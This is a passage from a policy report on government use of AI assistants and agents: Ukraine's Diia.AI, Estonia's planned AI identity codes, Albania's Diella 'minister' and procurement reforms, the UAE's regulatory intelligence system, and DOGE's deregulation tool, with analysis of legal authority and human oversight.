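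The benefits are still mostly projections. Apolitical reports a satisfaction score above 80% and a forecast that the app will save citizens more than a million hours a year. If each successful use saved ten minutes, that would require six million successful uses a year. Three million people tried the app in a month, so this is possible, but it depends on how many of them got the help they needed.

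### Whether the assistant decides anything

Officials' descriptions of this kind of system suggest real independence. Fedorov wrote that AI agents act as personal assistants, "autonomously executing all stages of task completion". In an August 2026 column for RBC-Ukraine, *Епоха AI-агентів* ("The age of AI agents"), Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, wrote that an agent can understand context, analyse large amounts of data, make decisions and carry out tasks.

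Diia.AI makes decisions in the everyday sense, since it chooses which of many services matches a user's request, but the legal sense is much narrower. Issuing an income certificate is a bound act, meaning that if the applicant has proved her identity and the register holds her data, the service must issue the document and can't choose what it contains. It may not even be an administrative decision under a definition like Estonia's, which requires an aim to create, alter or extinguish rights, because the certificate only records a fact. Her rights are affected later, when a benefits office or a bank relies on it.

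Most of the authority therefore lies in the register and in the rule about who may have a certificate. If an employer failed to report three months of a woman's wages, her certificate will show too little income whether she orders it in the chat, on a web form or at a counter. She has to ask the employer or the authority that keeps the register to correct it. She can mark Diia.AI's reply as "ineffective" and explain why, but her comment goes to the developers and doesn't change her record.

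Fedorov also acknowledged that Diia.AI may answer identical questions differently. This is tolerable in an explanation but not in an income certificate, which should show the same figure for two people with the same income, however they word their requests. Keeping the model away from the register data limits this variation to the conversation.

The test of effective authority gives a similar result. If the old web form would have produced the same certificate, the assistant hasn't changed the certificate's content, but it may have changed who gets one. People who would have given up on the form may now get the document, while others may end up with the wrong document or none if the model misinterprets a request.

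Traffic fines are a harder case, although the authorities have already imposed the fine by the time it appears in the chat. The assistant notifies the driver and offers a way to pay, and the ministry's list of services includes paying a fine but not contesting one. A driver with grounds to object may pay simply because it is the easiest option. Adding a link to the objection procedure beside the payment link would be a simple remedy.

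### When the state makes the first move

The assistant's influence will grow if it starts telling people what they qualify for. Danylo Tsvok, Kyslyi's predecessor as chief AI officer, gave RBC-Ukraine the example of a user who writes "I've had a baby". The agent would set out the paperwork and offer to apply for a BabyBox, the state's support package for newborns.

Under a later plan, citizens would not have to send a message first. In August 2026, InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026) reported that the ministry wanted the app to suggest programmes and payments using data already in state registers, such as whether someone is a student or belongs to a group with special entitlements. The ministry aimed to launch the first such service by the end of the year.

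This could help many people who have never heard of a benefit. But the software would have to assess eligibility before anyone had applied. If 10,000 people qualified for a payment and the registers identified 9,400 of them, the other 600 would receive no refusal, no reasons and no deadline for a challenge. They would be in much the same position as Ann Hansen, who lost about a year of her US benefit because a wrong answer delayed her application. They could be worse off than under the old system if they had learned to wait for the state to contact them. An ordinary application route would protect them, provided the app kept telling people about it.

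The e-Governance Academy's *Supporting regional entrepreneurship through the adoption of innovative technologies, including AI* (2026), a report for regions in Spain and Germany, explains that the EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public services and benefits as high-risk. These systems need risk management, documentation and human oversight. But for a chatbot that gives general information, the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

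The Academy advises regions to stay in the Act's lower categories by having the AI recommend and an official decide. This is a sensible way to design services, but it seems an optimistic reading of the Act, because a system can evaluate eligibility without making the final decision, and an official who approves its scores in a few seconds adds little oversight. Ukraine is outside the EU, so the Act doesn't bind its authorities at home, though Apolitical notes that Diia.AI still needs work to comply fully with European rules.

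ePermit, a less prominent Ukrainian system, may come closer to real decisions. It serves businesses that need permits and licences through the Diia portal, and it uses Gemma, another Google model. Google DeepMind's *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process* gives the aim as more efficient and accurate review of applications. A reviewer may have to judge whether a document proves what the applicant claims. A model that helps with that judgement could influence more outcomes than one that orders certificates, even if it is not called an agent.

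### Mira and the British jobseekers' assistant

*UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Khitam Al Amir, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates Cabinet reviewed plans on 25 November 2026 for an assistant called Mira, which the government intends to make available to all users of its services from March 2027. Mira therefore has no users, error rate or record of completed transactions yet, and its description as a "personal government assistant" could fit anything from a search tool to a successor to Diia.AI.

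A new federal decree-law limits what Mira may do. It bars AI systems from exercising federal bodies' discretionary powers, but allows them to analyse cases and recommend results. Al Amir also reports that using AI doesn't count as transferring or delegating a body's legal powers. Mira could presumably renew a document when the conditions are fixed, but an official would have to decide whether to make an exception for someone who doesn't meet one of them.

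Britain has planned a narrower start. In January 2026 its government selected the AI company Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the central website for public services, beginning with job seekers. The assistant would help them find jobs and training and understand what support was available. These tasks mostly belong to the levels of informing and recommending. The announcement described a pilot that had not yet started.

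### Estonia's identity codes for agents

Diia.AI and Mira are the state's own assistants, so a ministry can control which services they reach. Many people may prefer to deal with the state through a private company's assistant, which creates an identity problem. A digital identity normally gives access to everything its owner can access. If a citizen lets an agent log in as her to prepare a tax declaration, the same login may give it her health records and the power to sign contracts. The tax authority also can't tell whether it is dealing with her or the agent.

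Estonia plans to give agents their own identities. On 17 June 2026 the advisory board of Eesti.ai, an initiative of Prime Minister Kristen Michal, agreed to go ahead with "AI ID codes", and Michal backed the proposal. According to the Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), an agent would act for a person, company or organisation within defined limits, and others could verify and audit its actions. The owner might limit it to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or acting within a monetary limit.

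Suppose the owner of a small company authorises an agent to read her tax data, draft her value-added tax return and pay suppliers up to €500 at a time. When contacting the tax authority, the agent would identify itself with its own code. The authority's system would check whom the agent represents and what the owner has allowed, let it read the data and draft the return, and reject any attempt by the agent to submit it. The owner would read the draft and submit it herself. If she later found a mistake, the log would show what the agent prepared and what she approved.

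The limits would have to be well chosen. With a cap of €500 per payment but no cap on the total, an agent could still send a fraudster ten payments of €450, or €4,500 in all. Limiting the agent to drafting doesn't guarantee that the owner stays in charge either, since she may approve returns without reading them. The agent would then have considerable effective authority over what she tells the tax office, even without formal authority to submit anything.

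Michal said that it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. A code and a log can establish the first two, but responsibility is a matter for the law. The log might prove that an agent misread an invoice without establishing whether the owner, the company that sold her the agent, or neither should bear the loss.

The codes are so far only an agreed plan. In its June announcement, Estonia committed to developing a solution but gave no launch date or technical design. Each public body's systems would also have to recognise the codes and enforce the limits. If the tax authority's software can't read a restriction, for example, that restriction gives no protection in tax matters.

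RIA, the agency behind Bürokratt, also leads Aruait ("Reason Reserve"), a separate project on assistants that public bodies themselves would use. It is meant to produce the rules and technical solutions that Estonia's public sector needs to use autonomous AI assistants securely. RIA describes that use as still in the future.

Bürokratt is an obvious candidate because Estonia intends it to submit applications as well as answer questions. Some descriptions have overstated what it does. In February 2026 the e-Governance Academy called it a network of AI agents that answers a single question with data from several institutions, through X-Road, the state's data exchange system. Four months later, RIA described a much more modest service.

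To file an application, Bürokratt would have to work with a logged-in user's personal data, which its language model currently never receives. Ukraine's placeholders are one possible solution. In Estonia, a rule-based program can already grant or refuse a claim for unemployment benefit without an official. If Bürokratt could file that claim, a person might apply in a chat and receive a binding refusal without any official taking part, though the rule-based program would make the decision rather than the language model.

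## Albania's AI minister and the award of public contracts

Governments usually buy roads, medicines and computer systems through tenders, in which companies compete and a public body awards the contract to one. An award is an administrative decision that rejects every other bidder, and it can be worth millions of euros. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would make these decisions. By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that Diella had evaluated or awarded any tender.

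### How a tender works and where corruption enters

A tender has seven main steps, and people can rig each of them.

| Step | What happens | How someone can rig it | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical specification | The buyer describes what it wants and sets conditions for bidders | Add a condition that only a favoured company meets | Compare the draft with earlier tenders and flag unusual conditions |
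| Price ceiling | The buyer estimates the cost and sets the most it will pay | Inflate the estimate | Calculate an estimate from market prices and past contracts |
| Publication | The buyer advertises the tender and sets a deadline | Leave rivals too little time to prepare | Reject a deadline below the legal minimum |
| Bids | Companies submit prices and documents | Agree prices in advance or leak a rival's price | Keep bids sealed until the deadline and fetch documents from state registers |
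| Evaluation | The buyer excludes unqualified bidders and ranks the rest | Exclude rivals over trifles and forgive the favourite | Apply each condition equally and draft reasons |
| Award | The buyer names the winner and signs a contract | Depart from the ranking | Select the winner where price alone decides |
| Appeal | A losing bidder challenges the result | Bribe or threaten the bidder to withdraw | Assemble a record of how the buyer reached its decision |

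Prosecutors and journalists have described problems at most of these steps in Albania. VoxNews' *Almost zero competition in the 450 million Euro Grand Ring Road project* covers seven tenders held on the same day, including one for a lot of the ring road. Officials disqualified 35 of the 48 companies, some for leaving out a basic document such as a staff list and others for failing unusual technical criteria such as a specific noise licence. Six of the seven contracts went for between 94.5% and 96.1% of the price ceiling. These prices don't prove collusion, because a carefully estimated ceiling should be close to the real cost, but a bidder with few rivals has little reason to go lower.

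The price ceiling is at issue in the Llogara Tunnel case. Prosecutors allege that the buyer based its estimate on a draft idea instead of the final design. Alfapress' *Balluk's scheme revealed* reports that the technical project arrived three and a half months after the first tender opened. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) reports that SPAK, the special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, indicted Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku in October 2025 for allegedly manipulating procurement for the €190 million project. She denies the charges.

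Short deadlines can also limit competition. In January 2022 Albania's state electricity corporation held an emergency tender for power-generation equipment that stayed open for three days, although the law required ten, according to Transparency International's *Contract for energy assets worth €41 million under investigation for irregularities*. Two companies made offers. A buyer can avoid competition altogether by skipping the tender. Transparency International describes an €18.5 million contract awarded to a joint venture without the legally required procedure. The winners subcontracted the project for €6 million.

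Fixed rules are enough for some of the work in the table. A program can reject a three-day deadline and find the cheapest qualifying bid. If the law requires the buyer to accept that bid, the award is a bound decision. Choosing between two bridge designs on quality and deciding what kind of bridge to ask for both involve discretionary power. A language model could help with these tasks by reading bids or drafting specifications, but its assessment of a design is much harder to check than a comparison of prices.

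### From chatbot to "minister"

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs Albania's digital government, built Diella with Microsoft. The name comes from the Albanian word for sun. Diella started on 19 January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services. Microsoft supplied language models from OpenAI through its Azure cloud service, and AKSHI wrote the workflows and scripts that guide the replies. A later version speaks and appears as an animated woman in traditional dress.

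By September 2025, the Albanian Government had counted 972,000 interactions with Diella and 36,000 documents with its digital seal, or about four documents per 100 interactions, although one request may take several interactions. As with Ukraine's Diia.AI, older software still produced the documents, so the seal is not evidence that a language model decided who was entitled to them.

Rama presented Diella as a member of his new government on 11 September 2025. According to Aaj News' *Albania appoints world's first AI-generated minister to oversee public tenders* (2025), he said that the system would handle all decisions on public tenders and make them "100 percent corruption-free". IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) describes its job as overseeing all public procurement, a much vaguer power, since a system that oversees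 decisions might only alert an official to a problem rather than pick the winner. The government planned to transfer procurement tasks gradually, so even the promise that Diella would decide tenders was about the future.

### The decree and the constitution

The president's decree gave Diella no power. On 12 September 2025 President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister. Article 2 of the same decree gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", in the translation used by DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* translates the final words as "the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'". The translations differ on whether Rama was to set up a minister or a ministry, but both give him the responsibility and neither mentions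 tenders. A few days later Begaj decreed the names of 16 ministers, and Diella was not among them.

The president's office said Article 2 assigned the prime minister "a specific function" in line with the proposal of the party that won the election, as Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* reports. Journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution. He stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*.

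The main constitutional objection is that a minister must be a human being. DW reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet, to be a natural person. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way that no algorithm can be. The government had Diella's avatar reply in parliament on 18 September. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the avatar's claim that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". This reply doesn't address the requirement DW describes.

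An earlier case also counts against Diella's title of minister. In 2019 the president refused to appoint Rama's choice of foreign minister, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal. The court reasoned that the prime minister, parliament and the president share responsibility for appointing ministers, according to Exit News' *Constitutional Court Upholds President's Refusal to Appoint Foreign Minister*. By that standard, Rama's announcement alone could not have made Diella a minister.

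The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on Diella itself. The government's website still presents Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, so the title remains as a political label. In practice, the decree makes Rama accountable for whatever the system does, much as Estonian institutions are accountable for their programs.

### Tenders since the announcement

Rama soon described a much smaller role for Diella. At the launch of a platform for start-up companies, he said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" According to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*, he said that the system's job was only to process data and give quick answers, and that the government had not delegated final decisions to it. This is hard to reconcile with his September promise of a system that would handle every tender decision.

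The start-up platform could have more effective authority than Diella if its software ranks grant applicants and officials follow the ranking. Rama said that the platform would use AI to process companies' applications and replace the bureaucracy's automatic "no" with a transparent "yes". His description does not make clear whether the software checks forms for completeness or judges which businesses deserve money.

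There is no evidence that Diella worked on tenders over the following year. In October 2025, DW found it still answering simple questions on e-Albania and saw no sign that it had a real role in decisions. The information technology specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times report from January 2026, says that Diella was helping people apply for government services and was expected to start assessing soon which bidder was best qualified. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* still described work on tenders as a future role and noted that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee them.

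One claim contradicts this evidence. Koha and Charter97, which republished the New York Times report, both repeat a finding by experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations that Diella had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. The claim dates from December 2025, and neither outlet names a tender to support it. It also conflicts with the New York Times report itself, which describes bid assessment as still to come. A tender involves a buyer, a winner and losing companies with a reason to complain, so one evaluated by Diella would have left many traces, and the government would have had every reason to publicise it.

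In September 2026 Economy Minister Delina Ibrahimaj said she aimed to introduce AI in procurement by the autumn of 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a government press release from the Media and Information Agency. That would be about two years after Rama's announcement. She was speaking at the signing of an agreement for UNOPS, the United Nations agency for projects and procurement, to give Albania's new central purchasing body six months of technical support.

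### The November 2026 model and Gjoni

On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model for public procurement. Under this model, the Centralised Purchasing Operator will plan and run tenders for ministries and some other institutions. It became part of the budget discussions for the coming year so that ministries could plan their purchases earlier. Diella's avatar introduced the model in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports.

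In a speech that day, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system, which implies that the system did not yet exist. It would hold a virtual file on each business and draw on more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the examination and evaluation of bids. Rama said it was being prepared to offer solutions at every stage.

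The company files are the most convincing part of the plan. In the tenders that VoxNews described, officials excluded some large companies for failing to submit a staff list. If the new system can fetch such a document from a register, officials lose that excuse. This would reduce corruption and save honest bidders time, without requiring a language model to judge anyone.

The rest of the plan would give Diella influence over almost the whole tender. 24 Orë's *Rama* reported on 11 November that Rama wanted a procurement process conducted entirely through AI. Six days later the government said that humans would still make the decisions. The two statements are compatible if AI prepares everything and an official signs the result. But an official who receives the specification, ceiling and ranking from the same system may have little independent information for questioning the proposed winner.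 Diella could then have considerable influence over who wins, even if its formal role were only to recommend.

Rama also announced a second assistant, "Gjoni". *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster RTSH, said it would soon join Diella in procurement. In Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, Rama said only that Gjoni would deal with a number of procurement processes. He expected the two assistants to have much more control of the process in future. He promised that losing bidders could check its records by hand, one by one, and that humans would still make the decisions.

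A manual check would be a safeguard if the records were good enough. A company excluded for a missing licence would need to see the condition, the evidence the system used, its reasoning and any change an official made afterwards, all before the deadline for an appeal. The announcement did not specify what the records would contain or how long a bidder would have to study them.

### The charges against AKSHI's managers

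In December 2025 a special court placed the director and deputy director of AKSHI, Diella's developer, under house arrest while SPAK investigated them. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews, drawing on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports an order to seize more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

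By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and had also charged two owners of technology companies. The investigation was continuing, and none of the four had been indicted or found guilty. *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025), an opinion article in Tirana Times, treats the existence of the criminal group as established, but it is only alleged.

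Diella's development was not among the tenders allegedly affected, so the case gives no reason to think that anyone obtained the avatar contract corruptly or that the chatbot gives corrupt answers. The case matters because AKSHI also manages e-Albania and several state databases, which makes it an obvious candidate to run the new procurement system, or at least to supply much of its data.

AKSHI is also under the prime minister's authority, according to a Tirana Times report on the arrests. The decree makes Rama personally responsible for Diella. If AKSHI ran the evaluation system too, the technicians who maintain it would be in a single chain of command under the politician whose ministries buy the goods. This would be a weakness even if every accused official were acquitted.

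Outside organisations may also influence the system. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, presented "Diella 2.0" as part of its work on digital government. Critics objected that Albania was outsourcing a state function to a foreign private organisation. Advising on a chatbot is very different from controlling tenders, but the public would need to know who can change the system before it is used to evaluate them.

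### Anila Bisha's lawsuit

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor with a career of almost 40 years. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Bisha was at home watching the presentation of the new cabinet when she saw her likeness become a minister. According to her court filing, she signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed the use of her image and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She says nobody told her about the ministerial role.

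Bisha sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the private company that helped produce the avatar. She asked the Administrative Court to suspend the use of her image and voice until its final decision, and sought €1 million in moral damages. Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the case was mainly about personal data, because Albanian law protects a person's face and voice against use beyond the agreed purpose or period. The government replied that her claim had no basis.

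The court scheduled a hearing on the temporary suspension for 23 February 2026. In August, IntelliNews reported Bisha's allegations and the government's denial but no judgment, so the outcome remains unclear. A ruling for Bisha could force the government to replace the avatar, but it would not settle what the software may do in a tender.

Her complaint does draw attention to the avatar's change of role, from a portal assistant that explained how to get a certificate to a minister that speaks for a government. The title gave the system no legal power, but it affected Bisha. She said she had worried about what her double would say in parliament, and people began addressing her as "Minister Diella" in the street.

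### Procurement figures and the charge of publicity

The government's defence is that Albania had already improved procurement a great deal and that AI is the next step. In his November speech, Rama said that negotiated procedures without prior notice had fallen from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. He compared other figures with those of the European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030:

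| Measure | Albania | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a single bid | 23% | 32.3% |
| Contracts won by small and medium-sized companies | 93% | 46% |

Rama also cited a score of 81 out of 100 from SIGMA, a joint programme of the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that assesses public administration. He said it was the highest in the region.

The fall to 2.4% is impressive, and a few scandals don't justify dismissing it. But these measures can miss the kinds of rigging that prosecutors and journalists have described. A tender that stays open for three days instead of ten still has a notice, and a contract with seven bidders doesn't count as single-bid even if officials exclude six of them. In the tenders VoxNews covered, officials disqualified all but 13 of the 48 companies competing for seven contracts, leaving an average of fewer than two per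 contract if no company competed for more than one.

The figure for smaller companies has a different limitation: it counts contracts regardless of their value. As a hypothetical example, if smaller companies won 93 contracts worth €50,000 each and larger companies won seven worth €20 million each, smaller companies would have 93% of the contracts and about 3% of the money. The real share by value may be much higher. Rama acknowledged that the EU's economy has a different structure.

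He compared procurement scandals to a failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones do not. The comparison works for press coverage but is weaker as a measure of corruption, because patients and doctors usually notice when an operation goes badly, while a well-rigged tender looks like a successful one. In November 2025, EU officials found "some progress" against corruption but said it was still widespread in vulnerable sectors, according to Charter97.

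Critics regard the ministerial post as publicity. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used AI to create "a second center of attention", so that the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or programme. The parliamentary session at which the avatar spoke ended after 25 minutes amid opposition protests. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle funds. The AKSHI allegations don't establish that Diella served this purpose, particularly since they exclude its development.

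The milder criticism fits the evidence. In February 2026 Diella won an award for forward-looking government at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 submissions, although it had no known role in a tender. Rama also joked that the system was "pregnant with 83 children", meaning assistants for members of parliament. Commentary from Carleton University points out that such a spectacle can distract from gradual changes in how a government makes decisions about money. The new procurement system could become one of those changes, in which case the purchasing body's rules will matter more than the avatar.

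### Why an incorruptible evaluator would not be enough

Software gains nothing from a bribe, and it can apply the same conditions to every bidder. Using it to evaluate bids would remove some opportunities for corruption at that step, but anyone who wanted to steer a contract would have more reason to target the other steps.

Suppose a road should cost about €8 million. A corrupt official sets the ceiling at €10 million and adds a requirement for a noise licence that the work doesn't need. Company A bids €7.6 million and company B bids €7.9 million, but neither has the licence. Company C has it and bids €9.5 million. An evaluator that applies the rules perfectly excludes A and B and chooses C. The public pays €1.9 million more than A would have charged, and the record shows a saving of €500,000 against the ceiling.

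A careful human evaluator might have asked why a road builder needed that licence. A language model could also flag the requirement if its instructions allowed it to question the specification. But the official who wrote the condition could give a plausible reason for it, and the model might have no independent information about the site. If Diella drafts specifications as well as evaluating bids, it may be reviewing conditions it wrote itself.

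Someone could also manipulate tenders by tampering with the data. The planned company files will draw on more than 40 registers, and one altered entry on a company's tax debts or past contracts could disqualify it from many tenders at once. At present, a company that submits its own papers can see what the buyer receives. The new system would need to show each company its file before a tender and let it correct mistakes quickly.

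People could also tamper with the evaluator. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, argues that a system nobody can audit would suit corrupt officials, because they could favour a bidder through the code or the training data without leaving a trace. This risk is serious, but a well-designed system logs every change and the version used for each tender, which makes interference easier to detect. The log is much less useful if the people under suspicion control it, so a body outside AKSHI and the prime minister's office should keep a copy. Koha reports that Diella's work can be audited, but DW found in October 2025 that the government had published nothing about the system's training data, code or human supervision.

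When many institutions buy separately, a corrupt official can usually rig only the tenders of one. A centralised evaluator would apply both good rules and hidden preferences to every tender. An evaluator that gave one company a slight advantage in 500 tenders might also attract less notice than an official who handed it five contracts.

AI could be more useful for finding suspicious tenders than for choosing winners, and Rama mentioned risk analysis as one purpose of the new system. The software could repeat each evaluation with one condition removed at a time. In the road example, removing the noise licence would change the winner from C to A and cut the price by €1.9 million. Most such results would have an innocent explanation, because some licences are necessary, but an auditor would know which conditions to examine first. The same program could look for groups of companies that take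 turns winning, a pattern that an evaluator working on one tender can't see.

None of this helps if losing bidders are afraid to complain. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him so that he would withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The manual checks Rama has promised depend on losing companies complaining. An independent authority could reduce that dependence by reviewing a random sample of awards, whether or not anyone has appealed.

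## AI in drafting and reviewing laws: the UAE and the United States

A law or regulation binds more people than a contract award does, often for decades. The United Arab Emirates is building an AI system that would find gaps in its laws and draft amendments. In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting initiative, built a tool for choosing regulations to repeal, and the transport department planned to write new ones with Google's language model Gemini. No AI system in either country can make law. Officials and rulers still approve the text, but they see it after another person or an AI system has chosen what to change and how.

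### The steps from a gap to a published law

The US Congress passes statutes, and federal agencies fill in the details with regulations, which are also binding. A new law or regulation usually starts when someone notices a gap, a contradiction or an outdated rule. Lawyers research the existing law and write a draft, and analysts estimate its effects. A legally authorized body then approves the text, and the government publishes it.

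| Step | UAE system (planned) | DOGE's repeal tool | Gemini at the transport department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a gap | Scans laws, court rulings, services and foreign legislation | Marks existing rules that it finds no statute requires | Staff choose the subject |
| Research | Links each law to related rulings and services | Compares each rule with the statutes behind it | Unclear how much the model does |
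| Drafting | Proposes draft laws | Drafts the proposal and the final rule | Drafts the proposal |
| Impact assessment | Simulates effects on the economy and society | Adds a basic economic estimate | No known role |
| Approval | The Cabinet and the country's rulers | Agency leaders, usually after White House review | Agency leaders, usually after White House review |
| Publication | The government publishes the law, and the system tracks its enforcement | The agency publishes the rule | The agency publishes the rule |

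These systems have formal authority only to recommend, no matter how much of the text they write. They are also at very different stages. The UAE system is still in development, housing officials used DOGE's tool in the summer of 2025, and the transport department has one known AI-assisted draft.

### The UAE's Regulatory Intelligence Office

On 14 April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within its General Secretariat. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* describes a planned database linking federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. An AI system would use it to track the effects of laws, find gaps and regularly suggest updates. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*, these suggestions are meant to inform the Cabinet's reviews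 and decisions.

The UAE government set out the design in a white paper at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, written with the professional services firm PwC and Presight, an AI company majority-owned by the Abu Dhabi group G42. The main idea is a "Unified Regulatory Digital Twin", a live computer model of the country's laws and how they work in practice. According to the press release in Wolfenden (2026), *UAE Sets Global Benchmark for AI-Led Regulation with New Regulatory Intelligence Model*, the twin would monitor changes, propose amendments, simulate their effects on the economy and society, and connect to enforcement and the courts.

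Suppose courts in two emirates disagree about whether a delivery rider injured between deliveries was at work. The database would connect the labour law to both rulings and to records of compensation claims. The system would flag the contradiction and draft a clause to resolve it, and the twin would estimate how many riders would gain and what employers would pay. Legal specialists would review the draft before it went to the Cabinet.

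The database is the most convincing part of this plan, because a lawyer searching by hand can easily miss a ruling or a local law. Simulating the effects of the new clause is much harder. Employers might respond by hiring fewer riders or raising prices, and past claims can't show how they would react to a rule that has never existed. If the same system drafts the clause and forecasts its effects, one mistaken assumption about employers could lead to both a bad clause and a favorable forecast, and the Cabinet would need a forecast from another source to notice the mistake.

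The white paper also includes a framework called "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", in which AI assists legislators but humans make the decision at every critical point. The law firm Pinsent Masons takes this to suggest safeguards such as audit trails and kill switches. Another framework covers how officials would propose, test and introduce new uses of AI. PwC calls the paper a road map. Employees of the Cabinet's secretariat, Presight and PwC wrote it, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* (2026). The white paper describes what the partners intend to build and includes no independent assessment of whether the system works.

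### A 70% target and no known law

The UAE government expects AI to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, but the announcement didn't say how long lawmaking takes now, and the figure could mean either of two things. A law that takes ten months would take three if the time were cut by 70%, but almost six if the work went 70% faster.

On the first reading, faster drafting may not be enough to meet the target, which covers evaluation and enactment as well as research and drafting. If research and drafting take five of the ten months, even an instant draft would leave five months for evaluation and approval. Reaching three months would then require cutting two months from the time people have to check the text. Some of that time may be wasted, such as when a file sits on a desk, but some of it is the review that keeps the process under human control.

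The system was still under development in November 2026. Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister who heads the Cabinet's secretariat, said the government wanted to make it available in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي* ["Maryam Al Hammadi"], 2026). She described agentic AI that would find gaps and propose drafts for specialists to review. No enacted UAE law is publicly known to have come from the system.

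The UAE has nevertheless rewritten its laws quickly. The UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports that the government had updated 90% of federal legislation before this new phase. That is a reason to take the government's ambition seriously, but the new system did not produce those earlier reforms.

### Who approves laws in the UAE

Al Hammadi said in Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". The UAE constitution already assigns both to people. Under Article 110, the Cabinet prepares a federal bill and submits it to the Federal National Council, a largely advisory assembly. The bill then goes to the president and to the Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates. The Supreme Council must ratify the bill before the president signs it. The assembly can propose changes or reject a bill, but the president can still issue the law if the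 Supreme Council ratifies it.

The president and the Cabinet can also issue a decree-law together when the matter is urgent and the Supreme Council is not in session. The Supreme Council considers it afterwards. The UAE's new rules on AI in federal bodies are a decree-law and require human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

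These procedures give the AI system no vote, but they make the Cabinet's first draft important. Where parliament is powerful, opposition members and committees may rewrite a government bill, but in the UAE a draft that satisfies the Cabinet and the rulers faces less resistance elsewhere. The specialists who review the system's drafts may therefore be the most likely to question its choices in detail. The Cabinet also has an AI adviser (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026), so AI could eventually help with both the draft and the discussion of it.

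### DOGE's tool for repealing regulations

In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to work with DOGE to review all their regulations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's DOGE to Lead White House Purge of Federal Regulations* (2025). That July the Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation about an AI tool for the job. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, the presentation claimed that about 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations could be eliminated, and gave agencies until 1 September to complete their lists of regulations to cut. The aim was to eliminate half of all regulations by January 2026, the anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

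The legal group Democracy Forward obtained records from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that show how the tool worked. They include slides and instructions for reviewers (HUD, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, 2026). For each section of a regulation, the software fetched the statutes the regulation cited as its authority and gave them to a language model, along with the section and more than 8,000 words of instructions. The model then indicated whether a statute required the section, and marked whole sections or single clauses for deletion.

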